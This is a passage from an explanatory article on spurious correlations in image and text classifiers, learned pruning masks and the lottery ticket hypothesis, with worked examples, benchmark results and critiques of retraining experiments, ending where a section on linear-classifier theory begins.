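# Sparse subnetworks, spurious correlations and the lottery ticket hypothesis

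## Spurious correlations, subnetworks and how a mask is learned

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an animal, through layers of multiplications and additions. It multiplies by numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. A dense network, one with no weights removed, usually has far more weights than its task needs. In *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021) reviewed more than 300 papers and found that current methods shrink networks by a factor of 10 to 100 without significant loss of accuracy. The weights that remain form a subnetwork. One line of research, which began with the lottery ticket hypothesis, examines whether a subnetwork could have learned the task by itself. Another examines whether some subnetworks rely less than the dense network does on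 misleading patterns in the training data.

### Core and spurious features

An animal's background can be a spurious cue to its species. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives the example of an image-tagging service that recognised cows on an Alpine pasture with near certainty but missed a cow on a beach. The paper measures the effect with images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion, at 20 places in the American Southwest. The background hardly changes at any one camera, so a network can learn the place along with the species. The classifier got 19% of images wrong at the sites where it had trained and 41% wrong at new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered these error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new sites was still more than twice as high. The mix of species was similar at old and new sites, so it probably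 does not explain the gap, though lighting may explain part of it. *WildIng* (2026) still uses these images to study recognition across regions.

The shape of the cow is a core feature, which many papers call "invariant", because it determines the label wherever the data come from. The pasture is a spurious feature because it is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine it. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) write each example as x = v_c + v_s + ξ, where v_c is the core part, v_s is the spurious part and ξ is random noise.

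*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) defines an example as bias-aligned if a rule that uses only the spurious feature would classify it correctly, and bias-conflicting if that rule would get it wrong. A cow on grass is bias-aligned and a cow on sand is bias-conflicting.

A network does not always learn a spurious correlation in its training data. Nam and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits so that 99% of them had the colour assigned to their digit. A network trained on these images to name the digit scored 50% on test images in which colour and digit were unrelated, while a network trained on images without the correlation scored 96%. A network trained to name the colour instead scored 99.97%, although the digit was now just as strong a spurious feature. They concluded that a spurious feature does harm when it is easier to learn than the core one.

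### Measuring reliance on a spurious feature

Average accuracy is a poor guide here. For example, a hypothetical test set might contain 10,000 pictures, 95% of which show the animal on its usual background.

| Group | Kind | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | bias-aligned | 4,750 | 4,655 | 98% |
| Cows on sand | bias-conflicting | 250 | 100 | 40% |
| Camels on sand | bias-aligned | 4,750 | 4,655 | 98% |
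| Camels on grass | bias-conflicting | 250 | 90 | 36% |
| All | | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

A group is one combination of label and spurious feature, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the groups, here 36%. Unbiased accuracy is accuracy on a test set in which the spurious feature carries no information about the label. If every combination were equally common, the classifier in the table would score the unweighted mean of the four rows, 68%. A rule that used only the background would also have an average accuracy of 95%, but its unbiased accuracy would be 50% and its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

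Real networks produce results like those in this table. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a standard image network to predict hair colour from photographs of celebrities. Its test accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group. Its training accuracy was at least 99.9% on every group, so it did not reveal this gap. For the same task, *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports accuracy of 95.3% on average, 81.2% with the groups weighted equally, and 44.9% on the worst group.

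With many classes, unbiased accuracy slightly overstates how well a network classifies bias-conflicting images. In a balanced test with ten digits and ten colours, a tenth of the images are bias-aligned. On their most skewed digit data, Nam and colleagues measured 35.3% unbiased accuracy but 28.2% on the bias-conflicting images.

Five benchmarks recur in the literature:

- Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits with a colour that goes with the label, in a two-class version (digits 0–4 against 5–9, red against green) and a ten-class version.
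- Corrupted CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs of ten kinds of object, each kind mostly paired with one type of image damage. As Nam and colleagues raised the bias-aligned share from 95% to 99.5%, the unbiased accuracy of ordinary training fell from 45% to 18%.
- Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues built, has birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto water or land, with 95% of each kind on its usual background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.
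- CelebA hair colour is the celebrity task above, with gender as the spurious feature. Blond men make up 1,387 of 162,770 training images.
- CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious feature is the mention of a demographic group. The benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020) scores it by the lowest true-positive or true-negative rate across eight identities.

The Waterbirds test set splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds, so Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group's score by its share of the training set to get an average. The dataset also mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) corrects these labels in a separate set of results.

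### Training on the average and training across environments

Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over all n training examples, where the loss ℓ measures how far a prediction is from the label:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) trains a model to minimise its average loss on the training data. The model can learn any feature that lowers this average, whether or not the feature still predicts the label in other data.

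Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) also uses the source of each training example. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) observe that data usually come from several sources, which they call environments, and that shuffling them together discards information about which correlations are stable. For example, cows might stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, so the link between cow and grass varies while the link between cow and cow shape does not. IRM splits the network into a representation Φ, which extracts features, and a classifier w on top of it. It then minimises the summed loss over the training environments, under the condition that the same w is the best possible classifier in every environment.

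Their two-class Colored MNIST shows how the condition works. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit predicts the label 75% of the time at best. The colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. If Φ keeps the colour, the right confidence is 80% in one training environment and 90% in the other, so no single classifier is best in both. If Φ keeps only the digit, the right confidence is 75% in every environment.

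ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% on the test set. IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%, close to the 73.0% of a network that saw only greyscale images. IRM's condition is hard to enforce exactly, so in practice IRM uses a penalty that grows when a small change to w would lower the loss in some environment.

Later work is less favourable to IRM. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested IRM on another coloured version of MNIST, with two ways of dividing the data into environments. IRM never beat ERM, although training on greyscale images worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces Colored MNIST to two bits, the digit's class and the colour, and questions whether the practical version of IRM finds an invariant predictor beyond the linear cases covered by Arjovsky and colleagues' proof.

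### Subnetworks and pruning

ERM and IRM both determine the values of the weights, whereas pruning deletes some weights and leaves the values of the rest unchanged. The network's output is f(x; w), where x is the input and w is the list of all weights. A mask m is a list of zeros and ones of the same length, and the subnetwork is f(x; m ⊙ w), where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A weight with a zero in the mask drops out of the calculation. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, so 80% sparsity leaves 20% of them.

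Unstructured pruning can remove any single weight. Structured pruning removes whole units, typically neurons, and so deletes entire rows or columns from the matrices that hold the weights. Take a layer with three inputs and two neurons:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.9 | −0.05 | 0.4 |
| Neuron B | −0.1 | 1.2 | 0.02 |

Magnitude pruning, the most common method, removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. At 50% sparsity it removes −0.05, −0.1 and 0.02. A structured version might compare neurons by the total absolute value of their weights, 1.35 for A and 1.32 for B. It would remove B, including the largest weight in the layer, 1.2. Structured pruning leaves smaller matrices, which ordinary hardware multiplies faster, but it gives much coarser control over which weights are removed.

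Magnitude pruning uses no data when it removes weights. In a network trained to recognise cows, a large weight may encode the shape of the cow or the colour of the grass, and its size does not show which. Work on spurious features therefore relies mostly on masks learned from examples.

### Learning a mask on frozen weights

Most of that work follows a procedure that Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) devised in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* to find which weights in a trained network serve a particular function. The procedure starts with a trained dense network, whose weights stay frozen throughout.

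Each weight wᵢ has one trainable score lᵢ. The sigmoid function, σ(l) = 1/(1 + e^(−l)), turns the score into the probability of keeping that weight. Csordás and colleagues start every probability at 0.9 (a score of about 2.2), so the search begins with about 90% of the weights in place.

The next step turns the probability into a yes or no. Multiplying the weight by 0.9 would be simpler, but a mask of fractions could rescale the weights and so change the function that the network computes. The procedure therefore draws a gate for each weight. It takes two random numbers U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1 and computes

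s = σ((l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ)

where the temperature τ controls how sharply s moves towards 0 or 1. The gate b is 1 if s exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the network runs with the weight b·w. This is Gumbel-sigmoid sampling. The formula makes the gate open with probability exactly σ(l).

Rounding s to 0 or 1 makes training difficult because training needs a slope, and a step function is flat almost everywhere. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator. The forward calculation uses the rounded gate b, while the backward calculation, which works out how to change the scores, uses the slope of s as if no rounding had happened. A simpler variant leaves out the random numbers and opens a gate whenever its score is above a fixed threshold, handling the slope in the same way. This makes each pass repeatable, but the search never runs the network without a given weight until that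 weight's score falls below the threshold.

Without a penalty, the search could keep every weight. Csordás and colleagues therefore add α Σ lᵢ to the loss, which pushes all the scores down at a steady rate, so a gate stays open only if closing it would reduce accuracy enough to outweigh the penalty. At the end, they keep each weight whose probability is above 0.5 and delete the others.

Suppose one weight, w = 0.8, passes on a signal for sand, and the current image shows a cow on sand. The signal pushes the output towards "camel", so a smaller weight would lower the loss. Suppose also that the loss rises by 0.5 per unit increase in the effective weight b·w. Let τ = 1 and α = 0.01, and let the learning rate, which sets the step size, be 1.

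1. The score is 2.2 and the keep probability 0.900. The draws U₁ = 0.3 and U₂ = 0.8 give a noise term of 1.69, so s = σ(0.51) = 0.63 and the gate is open.
2. The slope of the loss with respect to the gate is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The slope of s with respect to the score is s(1 − s) = 0.234, and the product of the two is 0.094.
3. The penalty adds 0.01, for a total of 0.104.
4. The score falls to 2.2 − 0.104 = 2.096, and the keep probability to 0.891.

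The same weight helps on a picture of a camel on sand. With the same draws and a slope of −0.5 instead of 0.5, the score rises to 2.284 and the keep probability to 0.908.

The choice of images therefore largely determines which gates close. If 95% of them are bias-aligned and the slopes are as in this example, the average slope is −0.45 and the gate for sand stays open. With equal numbers of bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images, the slopes cancel, only the penalty changes the score, and the gate falls below the threshold after about 220 steps. Real slopes are less regular, because an image that the network gets wrong usually has a steeper slope than one it gets right. Still, a mask search needs some source of bias-conflicting examples or a substitute for them.

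Published versions of the procedure differ in small ways that can change the result. *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) penalises the absolute size of each score. Taken literally, that penalty pulls every score towards zero, which is a keep probability of 0.5, so it raises negative scores. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) starts each score at 0.9, which the sigmoid turns into a keep probability of 0.71. A search that starts there removes far more weights on its first pass than one that starts at a keep probability of 0.9.

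### Three claims about a subnetwork

Papers make three different claims about a subnetwork found by search, sometimes within one paragraph, and evidence for one claim may not support the others.

The lottery ticket hypothesis is a claim about trainability. It holds that a dense network contains subnetworks that, when reset to their original starting weights and trained alone, match the dense network's accuracy in at most as many steps. These subnetworks are called winning tickets. The definition doesn't restrict which features they use, so a winning ticket for classifying cows and camels could depend on the grass as much as the dense network does.

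A second claim is that the subnetwork generalises better than the dense network to data in which the spurious correlation is broken. Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) call such a subnetwork a functional lottery ticket in *Can Subnetwork Structure be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?* They train the full network, search for a mask, and then retrain the surviving weights from their original starting values. Unbiased or worst-group accuracy can test the claim directly. But because the final accuracy is measured after retraining, a good result shows that the pattern of connections helps, not that the trained dense network already contained a robust classifier.

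The strongest claim is that the subnetwork is the part of the dense network that computes a given feature. Csordás and colleagues describe weights as "responsible for" a function, and test this by deleting them and keeping the rest. Le and colleagues conclude that in a trained dense network "there exists a subnetwork that uses only invariant features". Their main evidence is worst-group accuracy, which supports robustness but doesn't rule out some use of spurious features. A subnetwork can do much better on camels on grass and still rely partly on sand to recognize camels.

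A subnetwork can also be robust without being a component that the dense network used. A network with only 1,000 weights has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible masks, which is more than 10³⁰⁰, and a mask search uses labelled examples and a loss to choose among them, just as training does to choose weights. With so many options, the search may isolate a calculation that the dense network was already doing, or it may build a new one from weights that served other purposes. Both kinds of subnetwork could reach the same accuracy.

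## Retraining experiments on winning tickets

Until 2018, when researchers gave the connections that survived pruning new random weights and trained again, the small network mostly ended up less accurate than the large one. The common interpretation was that a network needs its surplus weights to learn. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) suggested instead that the small networks did worse because they had lost their starting weights, and that a small network might learn well if it kept the weights it had before the first training run.

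### The hypothesis and its three conditions

The hypothesis compares two training runs. In one, the dense network f(x; w₀) starts from random weights w₀. Its validation loss, which is the loss on examples held out of training, reaches its lowest point at step j, when test accuracy is a. In the other, the subnetwork f(x; m ⊙ w₀) starts from the same random weights with a fixed mask m. Its validation loss bottoms out at step j′, with test accuracy a′. The hypothesis is that some mask m satisfies all three of these conditions:

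- accuracy: a′ ≥ a
- training steps: j′ ≤ j
- size: ‖m‖₀ ≪ |w|, where ‖m‖₀ is the number of ones in the mask and |w| the number of weights.

This is a claim that such a mask exists. It doesn't include a way to find the mask without training the dense network, and it allows for many such masks. It also doesn't quantify "much smaller", which matters because a network with enough surplus weights can lose a random selection of them and still train to full accuracy.

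Frankle and Carbin also conjectured, but said they had not tested, that training a dense network works by finding and training a well-initialised subnetwork inside it. Large networks would then train easily because they contain more candidate subnetworks. If the conjecture is true, a winning ticket is a working part of the dense network, whereas the lottery ticket hypothesis is only a claim about trainability.

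### Iterative magnitude pruning

To look for tickets, Frankle and Carbin used a loop that is now the standard method, iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Draw random starting weights w₀, store a copy, and set every entry of the mask to one.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Remove the 20% of surviving weights with the smallest absolute values.
4. Reset each remaining weight to its stored value in w₀.
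5. Return to step 2, and stop when the network is sparse enough.

If each round prunes 20% of the remaining weights, 0.8ⁿ of the original weights are left after n rounds, or about 21% after seven. Each round requires one full training, and the surviving subnetwork must then be trained once more to check that it matches the dense network, so a ticket at 79% sparsity takes eight trainings. Higher sparsity needs more rounds. Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, count eleven rounds to pass 90% sparsity, which comes to 1,760 passes through the training data if each round takes 160.

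Each round produces a candidate, and *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) defines the winning ticket as the sparsest candidate whose accuracy stays within a chosen margin of the dense network's. The search can show that tickets exist, but it is a very poor way to reduce training because it begins by training the dense network that the ticket was meant to replace.

Pruning in a single step also produced winning tickets on the smallest network, but repeated pruning reached the dense network's accuracy with fewer weights. Resetting the weights after every round worked better than resetting them only once at the end. In small networks, Frankle and Carbin pruned each layer at its own fixed rate. In deep ones, they ranked the weights of all the convolutional layers together because the layers differ so much in size. The first convolutional layer of VGG-19, a deep image network, has 1,728 weights and the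 last has 2.35 million, so equal rates would leave the small layers with too few weights long before the large ones ran out of weights to spare.

### What the original experiments found

The clearest results came from four small image networks. LeNet is a fully connected network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST. Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6 have two, four and six convolutional layers and classify small photographs from CIFAR-10.

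| Network | Weights | Steps in full training | Fastest ticket, relative to dense (weights left) | Largest accuracy gain (weights left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 266,000 | 50,000 | 1.6 times (21%) | 0.3 points (13.5%) |
| Conv-2 | 4.3 million | 20,000 | 3.5 times (8.8%) | 3.4 points (4.6%) |
| Conv-4 | 2.4 million | 25,000 | 3.5 times (9.2%) | 3.5 points (11.1%) |
| Conv-6 | 1.7 million | 30,000 | 2.5 times (15.1%) | 3.3 points (26.4%) |

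The claim that winning tickets learn faster comes from these retraining experiments. "Faster" means that validation loss reaches its minimum, the point where one would stop training to avoid overfitting, after fewer steps. Fewer steps do not necessarily mean less time or energy, because ordinary hardware does not skip scattered zeros without overhead. The advantage also depends on sparsity. LeNet's winning tickets reached the minimum earlier and earlier as they were pruned to 21% of the weights, then later with further pruning, until at 3.6% they were level with the dense network.

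The gains in accuracy did not depend on stopping training early. At step 50,000, when nearly all the LeNet subnetworks fitted their training data perfectly, tickets were still up to 0.35 percentage points more accurate on test data than the dense network. They had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy, a mild form of better generalisation. But the test images came from the same source as the training images, so these results do not show whether tickets rely on spurious features.

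The control experiment kept each ticket's mask but replaced its starting weights with new random ones. On LeNet with 21% of the weights left, the ticket with its original weights reached its lowest validation loss 2.51 times faster than the same mask with new weights, and was half a percentage point more accurate. Accuracy fell below the dense network's at 21% of the weights when the mask had new weights, but not until 2.9% when it had the original ones. The pattern of connections alone therefore does not explain the tickets' speed and accuracy on LeNet.

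The control gave less clear results on the convolutional networks. Conv-2 and Conv-4 with fresh weights kept their accuracy, and even gained a little, at moderate sparsity. In all the convolutional networks, a ticket's mask with fresh weights ended up no more accurate than a random mask of the same size, so the masks found by the search were useful only with the original weights.

Frankle and Carbin then used LeNet to try to find out what was special about those weights. The weights in a ticket moved further during training than the others did, mostly away from zero, so they had not simply started near their final values. Pruning the smallest weights before any training gave worse results than a ticket's mask with fresh weights, and drawing new weights from the range of values found in tickets helped very little. This suggests that tickets do not work simply because they start with large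 weights. The starting values did not have to be exact. Adding random noise half as large as the normal spread of the starting weights barely changed the outcome, and even noise three times that spread left the tickets ahead of the control.

Frankle and Carbin themselves mention a more mundane explanation for some of this. The search keeps the weights that end up large, so it tends to pick weights that grew, whether or not those weights form a unit.

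### Where resetting to the start fails

The method worked less well on more realistic networks. Frankle and Carbin trained VGG-19, which has 20 million weights, on CIFAR-10 at its usual learning rate of 0.1. Iterative pruning found no winning tickets, and the pruned networks did no better than networks with the same masks and newly initialized weights. At a learning rate of 0.01, the pruned networks stayed within one percentage point of the dense network's accuracy down to 3.5% of the weights. With warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero to 0.1 over the first 10,000 steps, pruning found winning tickets with as little as 1.5% of the weights.

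A residual network, in which some connections skip layers, behaved the same way, except that warmup never produced winning tickets at the usual learning rate of 0.1. At 0.01, its best tickets reached 89.5% accuracy, while the dense network reached 90.5% at 0.1. With warmup to a rate of 0.03, tickets with 27% of the weights also reached 90.5%. The paper calls this network Resnet-18, but it is the much smaller ResNet-20, with about 274,000 weights.

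*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) later explained much of this pattern by studying training noise, meaning the random order of examples and the random distortions applied to images. Frankle and colleagues made two copies of a network at some step k and trained both to the end with different noise, which gave final weights W₁ and W₂. They then measured the error of the blended network αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂ for 30 values of α between 0 and 1. The error barrier is the highest error along this line minus the average error at its two ends. If the barrier is below 2 percentage points, the two copies are linearly mode connected, and Frankle and colleagues call the network stable to training noise from step k.

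A network with two weights shows how a barrier can arise between two equally good solutions. Suppose the network's output is w₁ × w₂ × x and the correct output is x. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both solve the task exactly, but their midpoint (0, 0) gives zero for every input.

Among the dense networks, only LeNet was stable from its random starting weights. For the others, error along the line between the trained copies rose to the level of random guessing. These networks all became stable early in training, and the timing did not change when the copies trained for the full number of steps after the split. At high sparsity, subnetworks reset to their starting weights were stable in exactly the cases where they matched the dense network. The low learning rates and warmup that had made the original experiments succeed also made the subnetworks stable.

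The repair was rewinding. The loop stays the same, except that it stores the weights at an early step k and resets the survivors to those values instead of to w₀. For four networks on which resetting to the start had failed, the subnetworks became stable within the first few per cent of training:

| Network and data | Accuracy lost when reset to step 0 | Subnetwork stable from | Dense network stable from |
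|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3.2 points | step 500 (0.8% of training) | step 2,000 (3%) |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 2.8 points | step 1,000 (1.6%) | step 1,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.4 points | epoch 5 (5.5%) | epoch 18 (20%) |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 2.4 points | epoch 6 (3.5%) | epoch 28 (16%) |

The subnetworks matched the dense network's accuracy when their weights were rewound to about the training step at which they became stable. But stability does not guarantee accuracy, since randomly pruned versions of LeNet were stable, with almost no error barrier, and still less accurate than the dense network. The evidence is a close association between stability and accuracy in a handful of networks, and it does not show whether instability causes the loss of accuracy or both have a common cause.

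Rewinding experiments show that a sparse subnetwork can finish training alone, but nobody has shown that it could have trained alone from the start. By step 500, every weight in ResNet-20 has been influenced by all the others, so the rewound values contain a little of the dense network's training. For this reason, Frankle and colleagues stopped calling these subnetworks "winning tickets" and called them "matching" instead. Zhang and colleagues reset the surviving weights of their functional lottery tickets to their initial values, a method that breaks down in larger networks.

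Frankle and colleagues also identified the sparsities at which it is notable for a subnetwork to match its dense network's accuracy. In VGG-16, random pruning did no harm as long as more than 16.8% of the weights remained. Only iterative pruning worked between 16.8% and 1.2%, and nothing worked below 1.2%. In ResNet-20, the corresponding limits were 80% and 13.4%. So a subnetwork that matches its dense network with 20% of the weights remaining is notable in ResNet-20 but not in VGG-16, where random pruning works at that sparsity.

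### A stricter test

Ma and colleagues criticised the experiments on different grounds, arguing that a ticket achieves little by matching a poorly trained dense network. The original work trained ResNet-20 for about 78 epochs. When they reproduced that set-up with a learning rate of 0.005 and 91.4% sparsity, the dense network reached 88.0% accuracy, the ticket 87.1% and the same mask with fresh weights 80.3%, so the subnetwork appeared to be a winning ticket. After 160 epochs the accuracies were 89.6%, 87.4% and 82.9%, and the gap between the ticket and the dense network had more than doubled. When the learning rate was also raised to 0.1, the dense network reached 92.3%.

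They proposed a definition with five requirements:

- The sparsity is high enough to be useful, and the subnetwork trains for long enough.
- The subnetwork clearly beats a small dense network with the same number of weights.
- At its best learning rate, it beats the same mask with fresh weights at any learning rate.
- At some learning rate, it matches the dense network trained at that same rate.
- At some learning rate, it matches the dense network trained as well as possible.

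"Matches" means within 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on ImageNet, and a clear advantage over fresh weights means more than 0.5 points. A subnetwork that meets all five requirements is a "Jackpot" ticket, and one that meets all but the last is a "secondary prize" ticket. Earlier studies had found nothing better than secondary prize tickets.

Ma and colleagues found no clear Jackpot ticket across ResNets, VGG-16 and MobileNet on four datasets. MobileNet at 83.2% sparsity came close, with gaps of about 0.5 points on both comparisons. At 91.4% sparsity, the VGG-16 subnetwork matched the dense network, but it didn't qualify because the same mask with fresh weights also matched it. Secondary prizes were common on the small datasets and absent on Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. Giving the subnetwork its own learning rate made little difference. On ResNet-20 at 91.4% sparsity, the best subnetwork reached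 89.7% accuracy, compared with 92.4% for the best dense network.

They also offered an explanation for why the original starting weights help only at low learning rates. They compared the largest 10% of weights before training with the largest 10% after. At low rates the two sets overlapped more than chance would predict, so weights that started large tended to end large. At high rates the overlap disappeared, and so did the advantage of the original weights over newly initialized ones. This fits what Frankle and Carbin saw in LeNet, where surviving weights in the later layers had started out larger than average and then grown. A low learning rate preserves some of the initial ordering by size, so a mask chosen from the final weights also suits the starting weights. This effect is real, but more modest than the idea that the network contains a subnetwork with lucky starting weights.

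Ma and colleagues treat rewinding as a separate question. They found that it consistently improved the accuracy of the subnetworks.

### One network, many tickets

Grosse and Backes (2020), in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, tested whether each network has a single winning ticket, as the lottery metaphor suggests. They ran the whole pruning loop five times from the same starting weights, letting the noise in training vary. They did this for five sets of starting weights, using small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

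Each run ended with a different mask, and the overlaps between masks were scattered around the level expected for random masks. At 80% sparsity on the clothing pictures, for example, random masks would overlap by about 10% on the paper's measure, and the overlaps in the network's second layer ranged from 5% to 15%. Only the overlaps in the first and last layers were much further from the chance level. Few weights appeared in all five masks, and the number missing from all five was no higher than expected by chance.

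Two networks with different weights can also compute the same function, because swapping neurons within a layer reorders the weights without changing the output. Grosse and Backes checked for this by comparing the tickets' outputs, and found that no two tickets gave the same ones. This rules out exact copies, but not tickets that do nearly the same calculation with different neurons.

When they held part of the training noise fixed, the overlap rose above chance, even between tickets for different tasks, such as digits and clothing. Weights that recur across tasks can't be there because they encode a particular task, so the extra overlap probably reflects the shared starting weights and noise. The study is limited because the networks trained for only 15 epochs and some of the masks it compared had already lost accuracy, so not all of them were winning tickets in the strict sense.

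These results are consistent with the lottery ticket hypothesis, which requires only that some suitable subnetwork exist. They are harder to reconcile with the conjecture that training seeks out a particular subnetwork. If the order of the training examples determines which fifth of the weights survives pruning, then the mask depends as much on the training run as on the starting network.

*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov, 2026) reports a more extreme case in language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes answers, a program checks them, and training makes answers that passed more likely. The researchers took versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, chose 1% of the weights at random, and trained only those. Over 20 different random masks, nearly every run matched or beat training all the weights, on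 mathematics problems and on a sorting task. The measured overlap between masks was 0.5% of the weights that either one contained, about what chance predicts. Training as little as 0.05% of the weights still gave results close to full training, but performance collapsed below about 0.01%.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning of this kind changes the model's behaviour only slightly at each step, and only a few directions of change in the weights affect behaviour much. They estimate about 44 such directions in a model with 490 million weights. If no single weight dominates any of these directions, almost any random set of a few hundred thousand weights can produce the required change.

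Although these masks share a name with winning tickets, they don't remove any weights. The other 99% of the weights stay frozen at their pretrained values, and the model still uses them. The experiment shows that it hardly matters which weights change during this late stage of training, but it doesn't test whether 1% of the weights could perform the task without the rest. The results also have practical limits. The 1% runs used a learning rate 100 times higher than full training, training collapsed more often with masks than without, and the largest model had 1.5 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

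### Cheaper searches

Finding a ticket can take eight or more training runs, so researchers have looked for ways to find one early. Several methods score each weight before training begins, for instance by how much the loss would change without it, and delete the low scorers. These methods need little compute but are weak. Randomly shuffling the mask within each layer does little harm, so they seem to identify how many weights each layer needs but not which ones.

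Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, replaced these scores with a learned mask. Their method trains the dense network briefly (3,000 steps for ResNet-20) and then freezes it. It learns the mask much as Csordás and colleagues do, except that the gates stay fractional during the search, so no rounding step interferes with the gradient. The best version of the search trains the mask to make the sparse network's outputs resemble those of the frozen dense network, without using the labels. A second loss term pushes the number of open gates towards the target. The method continually rescales this term to the same strength as the output-matching term, and switches it off once the target is met. At the end it keeps the weights with the highest keep probabilities and trains them normally, starting from the values they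 had when the dense network was frozen.

For ResNet-20 with 1.44% of its weights, the comparison on CIFAR-10 was as follows:

| Method | Training cost | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative pruning with rewinding | 3,058 epochs | 80.9% |
| Concrete Ticket Search | 320 epochs | 80.3% |
| Quick version of the same search | 180 epochs | 79.0% |
| Best of three methods that score weights before training | 161 epochs | 70.2% |

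At 99.3% sparsity, the new search reached 74.0% accuracy in 7.9 minutes, while iterative pruning reached 68.3% in 95.2 minutes. Shuffling the new search's masks within layers or inverting its choices reduced accuracy, as did replacing the starting weights in a version that searches on untrained weights, so the masks hold information about individual weights.

The method seems sound and saves a lot of computation. But the accuracies are far below the roughly 92% of a dense ResNet-20, so none of the networks in this comparison is a winning ticket. Arora and Teuscher acknowledge that the advantage over rewinding is clear only at extreme sparsity, where no method still matches the dense network. The search also has the same limitation as rewinding, because it starts after 3,000 steps of dense training.

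Another way to save training compute is to prune during a single training run. Qureshi, Benhidour and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning*, remove the smallest weights a few at a time after each epoch and never restore them. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, their networks averaged 95.24% accuracy at 80% sparsity over five runs, compared with 95.27% for the dense network, and 95.06% at 90% sparsity. Removing random weights on the same schedule lowered accuracy by almost three points, so choosing weights by size helps.

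Their headline comparison is less reliable. They compare their 95.12% at 72.9% sparsity with 90.5% for the original lottery tickets, but the 90.5% comes from a network with 271,000 weights that Frankle and Carbin had mislabelled as Resnet-18. The ResNet-18 in the new study has 11.2 million weights, so even after pruning it has about eleven times as many as the older network had before pruning. More fundamentally, one-cycle pruning never resets the weights. It is a good way to obtain a sparse network that works, but it doesn't test whether that network could have learned the task by itself.

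### Practical use and theoretical value

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, conclude that the lottery ticket approach has not become a practical method. Nobody has a good way to identify tickets before training, the experiments are very sensitive to training settings, and it is unclear how much of the theoretical saving modern hardware could deliver. They quote Frankle, who said in 2023, "Today I really don't think people should be working on lottery tickets", but added that the lottery ticket paper still had much to teach about how to do science.

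Jeffares and van der Schaar nonetheless think that the hypothesis holds and that the work was indirectly useful. It shaped ideas about how sparsity interacts with the course of training. The intuition that a small share of the weights accounts for most of a network's performance also influenced quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision, and fine-tuning methods that update only a few weights. Their confidence that the hypothesis holds broadly is hard to reconcile with the sanity checks of Ma and colleagues, unless one accepts the looser definition, under which a ticket need only match a dense network trained with the same settings. Jeffares and van der Schaar also cite theoretical work on random networks that contain good subnetworks before any training, which is a different claim from the lottery ticket hypothesis.

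*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) studies what a ticket preserves, using very small networks in which one can see how the neurons encode each feature. In these models, a ticket is better described as a set of locations than as a lucky set of weight values. At these locations, the random starting weights already lie close to the code that the network will later use for a feature. Training the dense network reveals which locations are useful, and a mask that keeps enough of them lets sparse training rebuild the calculation. This would explain why LeNet's tickets tolerated so much noise in their starting weights, although no one has yet shown that this account holds in networks of realistic size.

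## Theory of why removing weights can block spurious features

The expectation that a smaller network relies less on spurious features comes from theory, not from the retraining experiments. Most of the theory concerns linear classifiers, which multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and predict from the sign of the total. Linear classifiers are far simpler than neural networks, but one can calculate exactly what happens when a mask removes some of their weights.

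### Many weak features against one reliable one

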